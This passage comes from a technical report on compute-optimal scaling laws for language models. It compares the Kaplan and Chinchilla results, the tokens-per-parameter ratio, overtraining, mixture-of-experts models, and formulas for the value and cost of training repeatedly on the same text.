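(The 2020 paper's uncorrected exponent was 0.88. Its better-known 0.73 includes an adjustment for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates.)

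The output layer turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Ignoring it understates the compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which is more text than was ideal for training a small model. Small models had to train on extra text to finish the warm-up, so the best amount of text seemed to grow slowly with compute.

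Learning-rate decay, which DeepMind suspected of causing the discrepancy, explained very little of it. In the last row the learning rate stays constant after warm-up, and the exponent still matches Chinchilla's. Decay does lower the loss, and by more as compute grows, but it hardly changes which model size is best. Pearce and Song reached the same conclusion with much smaller models. Matching the decay to each run raised their exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas DeepMind's explanation required it to fall.

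Pearce and Song attributed the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla results to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the vocabulary and position parameters, which are a negligible part of a large model but make up half of one with about 10 million other parameters. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so model size appears to grow faster with compute. Pearce and Song took the refitted Chinchilla law, removed those parameters, and simulated training runs over the range of sizes used in 2020. They got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with the original Chinchilla constants, which is almost exactly Kaplan's figure.

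*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports the same effect in a different kind of network. For the same small models, the exponent is 0.75 when the count leaves out the vocabulary parameters and 0.56 when it includes them. The two ways of counting converge at large scale, so Kaplan's advice and DeepMind's cannot both be right there, and the evidence favours DeepMind's.

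### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays fixed. Chinchilla's was 20, and this became the usual rule of thumb.

The main independent check was *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023), from the chip company Cerebras, which tested several ratios on the Pile and also found about 20 tokens per parameter to be best. Cerebras trained seven models at that ratio, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and the largest model's loss was within 0.5% of the forecast made from the others. The Pythia models, also trained on the Pile, had higher ratios because each was trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever its size. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia, at 25 tokens per parameter, had a loss 0.3% above the Cerebras curve for its compute, and the 2.8-billion-parameter one, at 107 tokens per parameter, was about 1.8% above it.

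The rule also holds despite the confusion over Chinchilla's parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and the ratio stayed near 20 each time, falling by between 0.6 and 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. When the study deliberately multiplied all the counts by a constant, the ratio changed but stayed flat as compute grew. Adding the same number to every count, or inflating the counts of small models while shrinking those of large ones, made the best ratio rise or fall with compute. Adding a constant is roughly the mistake that separates Kaplan's count from DeepMind's.

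The best ratio of tokens to parameters is not always 20, because it depends on the tokeniser, the dataset and the training method. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that in most settings the stable quantity is bytes of text per parameter, so a tokeniser that packs more text into each token lowers the best ratio. With the dataset and training method used for Llama 3, the best ratio was higher. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's scaling experiments gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens for a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta settled on 405 billion parameters.

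Researchers also disagree about whether the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed as compute grows. In the Farseer collection, Videau and colleagues found that it falls. Extrapolated to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their law gives 20 to 40 tokens per parameter, against about 380 for a Chinchilla law fitted to the same data. *Neural Scaling Universality* used the same collection and found that model size grows as the square root of compute, which implies a constant ratio. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the ratio rises, because a slight curve in their results suggested that the best large models might be even smaller than they predicted. Llama 3's ratio of 41 is evidence against 380 at that scale, but it can't establish whether the best ratio rises or falls with compute.

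### How much text larger budgets require

With 20 tokens per parameter, N is D/20, and C = 6ND becomes C = 6D²/20. Solving for D gives:

D = √(20C/6)

A hundredfold increase in compute thus calls for ten times as many training tokens. The next table compares this rule with the splits derived from the two sets of constants (tokens in trillions):

| Compute (operations) | 20 tokens per parameter | Refitted constants | Original constants |
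|---|---|---|---|
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Chinchilla) | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 13 | 12 | 27 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 41 | 36 | 94 |
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 129 | 110 | 329 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 | 340 | 1,150 |

At 5 × 10²⁸ operations, the rule of 20 also implies a model of about 20 trillion parameters. At that budget, the original constants imply more than three times as much text as the refit, so the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues found would by itself have made a shortage look much closer. All these figures assume that no token is repeated. A later section compares them with the amount of text that exists.

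Following Kaplan's advice would have postponed the shortage of training data. If tokens grew only 1.8 times for each tenfold increase in compute, a developer starting from Chinchilla would need about 25 trillion tokens at 5 × 10²⁸ operations. But the resulting model would have a much higher loss than the same compute could achieve with a better split.

### Why developers overtrain

The compute-optimal split minimises loss for a given training budget and ignores what the model costs to run afterwards. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, write the full budget as:

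total compute = 6ND + 2N × (tokens processed in use)

Both terms contain N, so the more people use a model, the more a developer gains by making it smaller and training it longer.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
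| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 |
| Gemma 2 9B (Google) | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 |

Llama 3 8B took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train. The refitted law predicts that a model with 33 billion parameters, trained on 640 billion tokens, would reach the same loss with less than a fifth of that compute. But the larger model would use four times as much compute for every token it processes after training. Llama 3 8B makes up for its extra training compute after processing about 12 trillion tokens, so overtraining saves compute overall if the developer expects more use than that. The estimate is rough because the law is least reliable when size and data are this far out of balance.

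*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds practical reasons to favor a small model. It fits into the memory of ordinary hardware, which helps customers adopt it. Compute budgets are also often flexible, since a developer can let training run longer. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that overtraining is even more useful when a model answers each question many times and keeps the best answer, because a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute.

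Overtraining increases the amount of text needed. At a fixed compute budget, multiplying the ratio of tokens to parameters by 100 multiplies the tokens by 10 and divides the parameters by 10. A developer who spent 5 × 10²⁶ operations at Llama 3 8B's ratio would need about 395 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the rule of 20 gives for 100 times as much compute. Where developers publish the numbers, they have so far overtrained their small models far more than their flagships, so a small model can need as much text as a very large one. Llama 3 8B used almost as many tokens as Meta's scaling experiments suggested for a model 50 times its size.

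### Mixture-of-experts models

Everything so far assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Parts of the network come in many alternative versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for a token, called active parameters, count towards compute, so C is about 6 × active parameters × D, while the total number of parameters can be many times larger.

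In over 280 experiments, Ludziejewski and colleagues found that more experts shift the best split towards text. At 10²² operations, their law gives a dense model 18.8 billion parameters and 89 billion tokens. It gives a model with 32 experts 12.2 billion active parameters and 137 billion tokens, about 1.5 times as much text. (Their dense models do best with only about five tokens per parameter, so the shift is more informative than the absolute numbers.) The effect shrinks with scale, from 2.6 times as much text at 10²⁰ operations to 2.0 times at 10²¹. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear at less compute than today's largest models use, but they trained no model with more than 2.7 billion active parameters.

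*Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, at all five of its compute budgets, as the share of active parameters falls, the optimal model has more total parameters but fewer active ones. With compute fixed, a model with fewer active parameters can be trained on more tokens. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), based on 446 experiments at Tencent and the University of Macau, reports that the best active share shrinks as models grow.

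The rate at which training text should grow with model size may not change, however. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same exponents as for dense models when size is measured in active parameters. In its derivation, extra experts mainly change the constants. If so, text should still grow in step with active parameters. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) already applies the rule of 20 this way, giving each of its models about 20 tokens per active parameter, even where the total is more than nine times the active count. Its main finding is that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when text repeats, so they may need more fresh text than the ratio suggests.

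Commercial developers use much more data per parameter. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active, and *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that it was pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages. That is about 1,200 tokens per parameter, or 11,000 per active parameter. Its pretraining used about a fifth more compute than Chinchilla's but 26 times as many tokens, some of them synthetic.

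## What does the formula predict if compute grows but the supply of text does not?

Because the Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size (A/N^α) and training tokens (B/D^β), it can also predict what happens when a developer keeps adding compute but has no new text. Suppose the developer has U unique tokens and trains on each of them once. D then equals U, and the data term stays at B/U^β. More compute can only pay for a larger model, which shrinks the size term towards zero. The loss approaches

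E + B/U^β

and no model can get below that, however large it is. This floor sits above the irreducible loss E, and only more text can lower it. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, it works out as follows:

| Unique tokens, read once | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 300 billion | 1.949 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.892 |
| 15 trillion | 1.849 |
| 41 trillion | 1.839 |
| No limit | 1.817 |

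The formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla, which was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For an infinitely large model trained on the same amount of text, it predicts a loss only 0.08 lower. Training that model on ten times as much text would remove 57% of the gap between its predicted loss and E.

### Three tenfold increases in compute

Consider a developer who spends 5 × 10²⁶ operations on a model with 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion training tokens, which is about 20 tokens per parameter. The refitted constants give:

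- Size term: 482 / (2 × 10¹²)^0.3478 = 482 / 18,980 = 0.0254
- Data term: 2,085 / (4.1 × 10¹³)^0.3658 = 2,085 / 95,400 = 0.0219
- Loss: 1.817 + 0.0254 + 0.0219 = 1.864

The developer's compute then grows in three steps, tenfold each time. If new text is available, parameters and tokens can each grow by a factor of 3.2 at every step, but if it isn't, the number of parameters has to grow tenfold. The last column shows how much compute, as a multiple of the starting amount, would match the larger model's loss if text were plentiful.

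| Compute (operations) | Fall in loss, model and text grow | Fall in loss, only the model grows | Equivalent compute with plentiful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁷ | 0.016 | 0.014 | 7 times |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 0.011 | 0.006 | 23 times |
| 5 × 10²⁹ | 0.007 | 0.003 | 43 times |

Without new text, the first tenfold increase in compute still gives the developer 88% of the improvement that new text would have allowed. The size and data terms start out about equal. Growing both the model and the data cuts each term by about a third, while putting all the compute into the model cuts the size term by 55% and leaves the data term unchanged, so the total reduction is nearly the same. After this first increase, the size term is about half the data term, so enlarging the model again lowers the loss by much less. The second tenfold increase gives 60% of the improvement available with new text, and the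 third gives 40%.

However much more the developer spends, the model will never do better than a run with plentiful text and 76 times the starting compute.

In practice, the shortage's effect on the loss would be hard to see. The two losses differ by 0.002 after the first step and by 0.010 after the third, both less than the variation of about 0.02 that Kaplan's team attributed to the random starting point. If very large models vary as much as the team's small ones did, you could not detect the shortage from a single pair of runs, even at a thousand times the starting compute.

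### How far outside the evidence this is

These figures lie far beyond the experiments used to fit the law's constants. The starting model in the example is about 125 times as large as the largest one Hoffmann and colleagues trained for the fit, and it uses over 100,000 times the compute of their largest fixed budget. The last model has 2 quadrillion parameters. In Li and Maddison's tests, the law's errors were growing quickly at about 100 times the compute used to fit it, so the example is useful for showing the shape of the curve, but its figures are not reliable to the third decimal place.

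The data term is particularly uncertain. For 41 trillion tokens, it is 0.054 with DeepMind's original constants and 0.022 with the refit, or 0.009 if the refit includes the five unusual runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded. The estimated penalty for having no more text therefore varies by a factor of six, depending on the fit. With the original constants, the first tenfold increase in compute would deliver only 62% of the improvement available with new text, and the shortage would show up much sooner. The starting split between parameters and tokens is uncertain too, because the refit is compatible with a best ratio of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter above 10²⁶ operations.

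The law probably also predicts too low a loss when only the model grows. Over the three steps, the ratio of tokens to parameters falls from 20 to 2, then 0.2, then 0.02. The last two ratios are in the range of the five excluded runs, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute.

The existence of the floor is more certain than its height. For example, it doesn't depend on the size and data terms simply adding. The version of the law by Videau and colleagues, which has an extra exponent k, also has a floor, at E + (B/U^β)^k.

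### Training on the same text more than once

A developer who runs out of new text can train on the old text again, but the Chinchilla law does not cover repeated text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) first extended the law to do so in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, and other researchers have since disputed their extended law.

The team, from the AI company Hugging Face, Harvard and the University of Turku, trained more than 400 models. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters and trained on up to 900 billion tokens in total, with as many as 1,500 passes over their data. Most of the text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each run repeated its whole dataset, reshuffling it after every epoch (a complete pass). The smaller datasets were subsets of the larger ones, which made it less likely that a run would do better just because it had better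 text.

One set of experiments fixed the compute and varied how much of the training text was unique. The largest models in this set had 8.7 billion parameters and trained on 178 billion tokens in total. One trained on 178 billion different tokens once, another on 44 billion four times, and so on up to 44 passes, or epochs, over 4 billion. The four-epoch model's loss on unseen text was only 0.5% higher than the one-epoch model's. The researchers also tested the models on 19 language tasks, with scores rescaled so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect result 100. The average score was 26.2 for one epoch, 26.8 for four, 22.4 for 14 and 18.3 for 44.

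Another set of experiments held the amount of unique text fixed and increased the compute. For 100 million tokens (roughly what remains after filtering a public web collection for Basque or Slovenian), the Chinchilla law recommends a model of about 7 million parameters trained for one epoch. The lowest loss, less than half that of the one-epoch model, came from using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and training for 20 to 60 epochs. This is a very inefficient use of compute, but it shows that a model can learn much more from the text than it does in a single pass.

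### Effective data

Muennighoff and colleagues turned these results into a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss as the repeated text. The derivation starts from a simple assumption:

1. On each pass, the model learns a fraction δ of what remains to be learned from a token. Each pass is therefore worth (1 − δ) times the pass before.
2. After R epochs, the effective data is U × [1 + (1 − δ) + (1 − δ)² + … + (1 − δ)^(R−1)], a geometric series.
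3. Write R* for (1 − δ)/δ, which is what all possible repeats would add up to, measured in first passes. If δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), and the sum becomes approximately:

effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

The approximation is good enough even when δ is fairly large. With δ = 0.25 and five epochs, the exact series gives 3.05U and the formula gives 3.21U. Substituting the effective data for D in the Chinchilla law gives the predicted loss.

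The fitted R* was 15.4, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the one before. For a developer with 1 trillion unique tokens (all amounts in trillions):

| Epochs | Training tokens | Effective tokens | Effective tokens gained from one more epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 16 | 10.6 | 0.37 |
| 40 | 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 | 0 |

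The first few repeats are nearly as good as new text. By the 40th epoch, another pass takes as much compute as the first but is worth less than a tenth as much. However many times a text is repeated, it is never worth more than new text 1 + R* times its length, so repetition lowers the floor on loss but does not remove it. With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the floor for 1 trillion unique tokens falls from 1.902 to 1.848.

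### The discount on excess parameters

Repetition was only half of the new law. The Chinchilla law implies that going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the loss by the same amount whether the dataset contains a billion tokens or just one, which can't be right. So Muennighoff and colleagues discounted parameters in the same way as repeats. They took the compute-optimal model size for the unique tokens, about one parameter for every 20, and called it U_N. Anything above it counts for progressively less:

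effective parameters = U_N × [1 + R_N* × (1 − e^(−(N/U_N − 1)/R_N*))]

The fitted R_N* was 5.3, so the formula limits a model's effective size to 6.3 times the size that suits its text. The corresponding value for repeated data was much higher, at 15.4, which implies that a developer short of text should put more of any extra compute into epochs than into parameters.

The team tested the advice with 25 billion unique tokens and a budget of 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a lower loss than the model size the Chinchilla law recommended, 8.7 billion parameters trained for seven epochs. They also applied the formula to Galactica, a model for scientific text with 120 billion parameters, whose developers had trained it for 4.25 epochs on 106 billion tokens. They calculated that 40 billion parameters and nearly 13 epochs would have been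 better.

The two discounts make a large difference to the earlier example. Suppose the developer with 41 trillion tokens grows the model by a factor of 3.2 at each step and makes up the rest with repetition, reaching 3.2, 10 and then 32 epochs. This table combines the refitted Chinchilla constants with Muennighoff's two discounts:

| Tenfold increase | New text | One epoch, only the model grows | Repeated text | Repeated text, with excess parameters also discounted |
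|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| Second | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Third | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

If only repeated text loses value, repetition makes up for nearly all of the shortage across a thousandfold increase in compute. If excess parameters also lose value, the third step is no better than it would have been with a single pass over the text. So the prediction at large scale depends heavily on whether excess parameters really do lose value.

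### Reasons to doubt the fitted numbers

Muennighoff and colleagues obtained the two R* values by fitting the five Chinchilla constants to 54 of DeepMind's runs on C4, then holding those constants fixed and fitting the discounts to 182 of their own runs. The resulting formula explained 78% of the variation in loss, compared with 14% for the Chinchilla law with no discounts. But when they discounted only repeats, the best R* was 2.9 instead of 15.4, and the fit was nearly as good, at 74%. The value of 15.4 therefore depends on including the other discount.

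Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found a problem with the borrowed constants. DeepMind's runs had used a different tokeniser and different training code, and the constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's single-epoch runs, where repetition plays no part. Constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With this correction, the best value of R_N* rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which amounts to no discount, and the advice reversed to favour larger models and fewer epochs. This diagnosis of the fit looks convincing to me, but it doesn't explain why the smaller model won the direct test, a single pair of runs with 25 billion tokens.

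The value of R* for repeats also varies between sets of experiments. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 from their own models and 24 from refitting the constants to Muennighoff's published runs. With 1 trillion unique tokens, those values imply ceilings of about 9 trillion and 25 trillion effective tokens. At four epochs, they give 3.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion, close to the original 3.7 trillion. The choice of fit therefore changes the ceiling a lot but has little effect on the finding that a few repeats are almost as good as fresh text.

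The formula also cannot represent cases where repeating data makes a model worse. Later experiments have found such cases, and Muennighoff and colleagues had already seen some. The loss of some of their models, including those trained for 44 epochs, rose partway through training and was much higher than the formula predicted. The team removed most such runs from the fit, reasoning that a developer could always stop training early or use a smaller model.

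### Adding code and relaxing filters

Muennighoff and colleagues also tried two ways to get more training text without collecting more prose. They compared these on the 19 language tasks instead of by loss, because loss unfairly favors a model whose training mix resembles the unseen test text.

The first was to replace some of the English with Python code. For models of 4.2 billion parameters trained on 84 billion tokens, the average score was 22.1 with no code, 23.8 with half code and 19.3 with 90% code. Most of the gain at half code came from bAbI, a test of keeping track of people and objects through a short story, where the score rose from 0 to 23. Without bAbI, the average was 23.4 with no code and 23.8 with half code, so replacing half the English caused no visible loss. For the smaller models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the average without bAbI fell from 22.0 to 20.1.

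The paper concludes that code can double the supply of training tokens, and that training for four epochs on the doubled dataset should work as well as training on eight times as much unique text. That is a reasonable reading of the results for the larger models, but it concerns scores on these tasks, and a model trained on more code and less English still predicts English less well.

The other approach was to relax the filters that developers use to clean web text, since these can discard most of it. The team tested two filters on C4 with the 4.2-billion-parameter models, repeating the filtered text to make up the 84 billion tokens:

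- Removing every document that shared a passage of 100 characters with another left only 21 billion tokens. The average score was 20.5, against 22.2 for unfiltered text.
- Keeping the quarter of the text that a small model trained on Wikipedia found easiest to predict left 44 billion tokens. The average score was 25.3.

A developer with text as clean as C4 could therefore skip strictly removing duplicates and keep the extra tokens. But on OSCAR, a noisier web collection, removing duplicates raised the average from 21.4 to 22.8. Relaxing the Wikipedia-based filter would have been a mistake on either collection at this model size, because about two passes over the best quarter of C4 beat a single pass over unfiltered text.

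## When does repeating the same text stop helping, or do harm?

The effective-data formula cannot predict harm from repetition. It counts U unique tokens read R times as at least U fresh ones, so the predicted loss is never higher than after a single epoch. In real models, repetition can raise the loss. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) compared 80 repeated runs with a single epoch on the same unique tokens, and 21 of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

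Muennighoff and colleagues left most of the runs harmed by repetition out of their main fit. They also tried a version in which the exponents α and β shrink as repetition grows, and fitted it to 296 runs that included the harmed ones. This version could produce a rise in loss, but it overestimated the value of repeated text, so they dropped it. The rise was also hard to fit because, with 100 million unique tokens, some models got worse at around 200 epochs and then improved again with more epochs. They suspected that better safeguards against overfitting would prevent the rise.

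### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the formula. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens from FineWeb, a filtered collection of web text, for up to 16 epochs. (The repeated runs used in the fit covered a narrower range, from 25 million to 500 million parameters and from 50 million to 800 million unique tokens.)

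They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the repeated runs as if every token were fresh. The actual losses were higher than predicted, and the gap grew with the number of extra epochs. It was wider for larger models and smaller datasets. The simplest formula that captures this adds one term:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/(R × U)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

Repeated tokens count in full in the data term, and the last term charges for overfitting. With a fitted P of 0.023, this explained 95% of the variation among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A fuller version explained over 99%, using this penalty:

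P × (R − 1)^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

The fitted exponents were δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64. Doubling the extra epochs therefore multiplies the penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the unique text divides it by 1.8. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, the fuller version gives:

| Epochs | Data term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.406 | 0 | 3.90 |
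| 2 | 1.046 | 0.005 | 3.55 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.033 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.135 | 3.21 |
| 12 | 0.486 | 0.288 | 3.27 |
| 16 | 0.430 | 0.484 | 3.41 |

Repeating the text helps a great deal at first, because the data term falls much faster than the penalty rises. After about eight epochs, the added penalty outweighs the gain. Training for 16 epochs takes four times as much compute as training for four and produces a worse model.

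The size of the penalty depends on the training setup. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the simple version to Muennighoff's published runs, it still outperformed the effective-data formula, but P was only 0.0029, an eighth of its value on their own runs. The exponent δ in the fuller version fell to 1.04, so the harm in those runs grew almost in proportion to the extra epochs instead of accelerating. Stronger weight decay, a safeguard against overfitting, also shrinks the penalty.

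### Training the models each law recommends

When the amount of text is fixed, the penalty changes how a developer should allocate compute. Under the Chinchilla law, which counts repeated text as fresh text, the best number of epochs keeps rising with compute. Under Muennighoff's law, it rises more slowly but never falls. Under the fuller penalty, it falls once compute passes a certain level, and the developer should put the compute into a larger model instead.

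Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the model that each law recommended. The table gives perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

| Unique tokens and compute | Chinchilla law | Effective data and parameters | Added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million, 5 × 10¹⁸ | 25.31 (280M parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700M, 5 epochs) |
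| 500 million, 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.95 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million, 2 × 10¹⁹ | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

The last two rows use the same amount of text. Doubling the compute worsened the models chosen using the two older laws but improved the one chosen using the new law. In the last row, the new law's model had a loss 0.087 lower than the model chosen using Muennighoff's law. It also did best on average across 19 language tasks.

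This is a stronger test than checking how well a law fits old runs, because three laws can fit them about equally well and still lead to different choices of model. One weakness is that every model was trained with the same learning rate, which Li and colleagues found can change the recommended model size considerably.

At the standard weight decay, adding compute eventually made models worse, even when developers followed the new law. With 500 million unique tokens, increasing compute to 3 × 10¹⁹ operations raised perplexity from 17.73 to 18.16, using the law's recommended 5 billion parameters and two epochs. With 250 million tokens, increasing compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations raised perplexity from 22.91 to 23.13.

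### What a repeat is worth, and what it costs

Whether repetition looks good or bad depends on the comparison. Chai and Xiong compared each repeated run with two single-epoch runs of the same model. One used the same unique tokens, and so less compute, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who has no more text. The other used the same compute, with fresh text in place of every repeat, which is the relevant comparison for a developer who could collect more.

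The value of a repeat comes from finding how much fresh text would have given the same loss:

value of a repeated token = (equivalent fresh tokens − U) / (D − U)

A repeated token has a value of 1 if it helps as much as a fresh one, and 0 if it doesn't help at all. A model with 59 million parameters that read 25 billion tokens twice did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The 25 billion repeated tokens therefore counted for as much as 21.2 billion fresh ones, which gives each a value of about 0.85. This estimate is uncertain because the loss curve is so flat at that point that an error of 0.002 in the measured loss would move the value to anywhere between 0.63 and 1.12.

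The main experiment covered models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, trained on between 5 and 300 tokens per parameter for 1 to 16 epochs. A second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of fresh text at every budget. By eight epochs, the average value of a repeat had fallen to zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter, but was still about 0.65 at 300. Chai and Xiong summarised this with the epoch count at which repeats are worth half as much as fresh tokens:

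R at half value ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

Here D includes the repeats. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula gives 2.7 × 2.05, or about 5.5 epochs. At 300, it gives 2.7 × 3.93, or about 10.6. Model size hardly matters at a fixed ratio. Muennighoff's older formula, with its constant of 15.4, implies that the average repeat keeps at least half its value until about 25 epochs, whatever the ratio. Small, heavily overtrained models should therefore tolerate more epochs than compute-optimal ones, but fewer than the older formula suggested.

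The comparison at equal compute gives a formula for the cost:

extra loss = 0.0203 × z^1.07, where z = (R − 1) × N/U

So z, the number of extra epochs divided by the unique tokens per parameter, is the same quantity as in the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues. Chai and Xiong count all parameters, including those for the vocabulary, and measure loss in bits per byte of raw text rather than per token. At roughly four bytes to a token, 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 in the per-token loss used elsewhere in this report.

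Training for four epochs on a total of 20 tokens per parameter uses 5 unique tokens per parameter, so z is 3/5 and the extra loss is about 0.01 bits per byte. With 16 epochs and the same total, z is 12 and the extra loss is about 0.29 bits per byte.

### Why earlier studies seemed to conflict

Before 2026, the advice on repetition was contradictory. Muennighoff and colleagues found four epochs almost harmless. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) found that repeating a small part of the training text could markedly damage a model. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) found that repetition harmed larger models more.

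Chai and Xiong attribute the differences to what each study held fixed. Muennighoff's models had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so four epochs gave a small z. Xue and colleagues gave every model the same unique text, so z rose in proportion to model size. Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small subset many times, which made z very large for that subset.

They checked the explanation with experiments of their own. When models of 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters each had 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4. On computer code it drifted down slightly, from 3.1 to 2.5. When all models had the same billion unique tokens, the best number fell from about 15 epochs at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. These are the losses from that experiment, in bits per byte:

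| Parameters | 1 epoch | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 127 million | 1.106 | 1.060 | 1.032 | 1.018 | 1.015 | 1.019 |
| 252 million | 1.084 | 1.035 | 1.007 | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.028 |
| 511 million | 1.095 | 1.028 | 0.994 | 0.993 | 1.025 | 1.087 |
| 1 billion | 1.070 | 1.006 | 0.979 | 1.001 | 1.089 | 1.260 |
| 2 billion | 1.054 | 0.989 | 0.964 | 1.009 | 1.174 | 1.550 |

A larger model needs fewer epochs only if the amount of unique text doesn't grow with the model. A developer is in this situation when its compute keeps growing but it has no new text to add.

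### Where the two 2026 papers still disagree

Chai and Xiong also used their formula to calculate how to divide compute between parameters and epochs when the amount of text is fixed. Under the formula, it is best to increase both together, each roughly as the square root of compute, until the predicted loss stops falling. For 500 million unique tokens, the predicted loss is lowest at 164 million parameters, 5.3 epochs and 2.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. For a billion, it is lowest at 297 million parameters and 5.6 epochs. Using more compute than the amount that gives the lowest loss raises the predicted loss, however the developer divides it.

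Lovelace and colleagues recommend cutting epochs at high compute. Their models trained on 500 million tokens were still improving at 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, nearly eight times the compute at which Chai and Xiong's formula reaches its minimum.

Much of the conflict arises because the papers cover different ranges of training tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong's prediction covers only models with at least 5, and the successful 2.2-billion-parameter model had 0.7. They acknowledge that larger models outside their range could bring further gains.

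The table above supports this. With a billion unique tokens, the model with 2 billion parameters reached 0.964 after four epochs, well below anything the 252-million-parameter model achieved, although the formula predicts the minimum near that smaller size. Moving down one row and left one column keeps compute roughly constant, so the table also allows comparisons at equal compute. From 127 million parameters at four epochs to 2 billion at four epochs, a sixteenfold range of compute, the best run at each level used four epochs. The best model size therefore increased with compute while the best number of epochs stayed the same, which falls between the two papers' recommendations.

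The training methods differed too. Lovelace and colleagues used ordinary weight decay, while Chai and Xiong used none and a different optimiser, so their models probably overfitted sooner. The disagreement may matter little in practice near the optimum, where the loss is flat. In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, ignoring the harm from repetition when choosing a model would have raised the loss by at most 0.002 bits per byte, up to the point where more compute stops helping.

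### Repeating only part of the text

Real training sets seldom repeat all their text equally often. Developers deliberately repeat some sources, and web collections contain duplicates that filters missed. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied uneven repetition by drawing 90% of the training tokens from fresh documents and 10% from a smaller pool of repeated documents. They kept the 10% share fixed and changed only the size of the pool, so a smaller pool meant more repeats.

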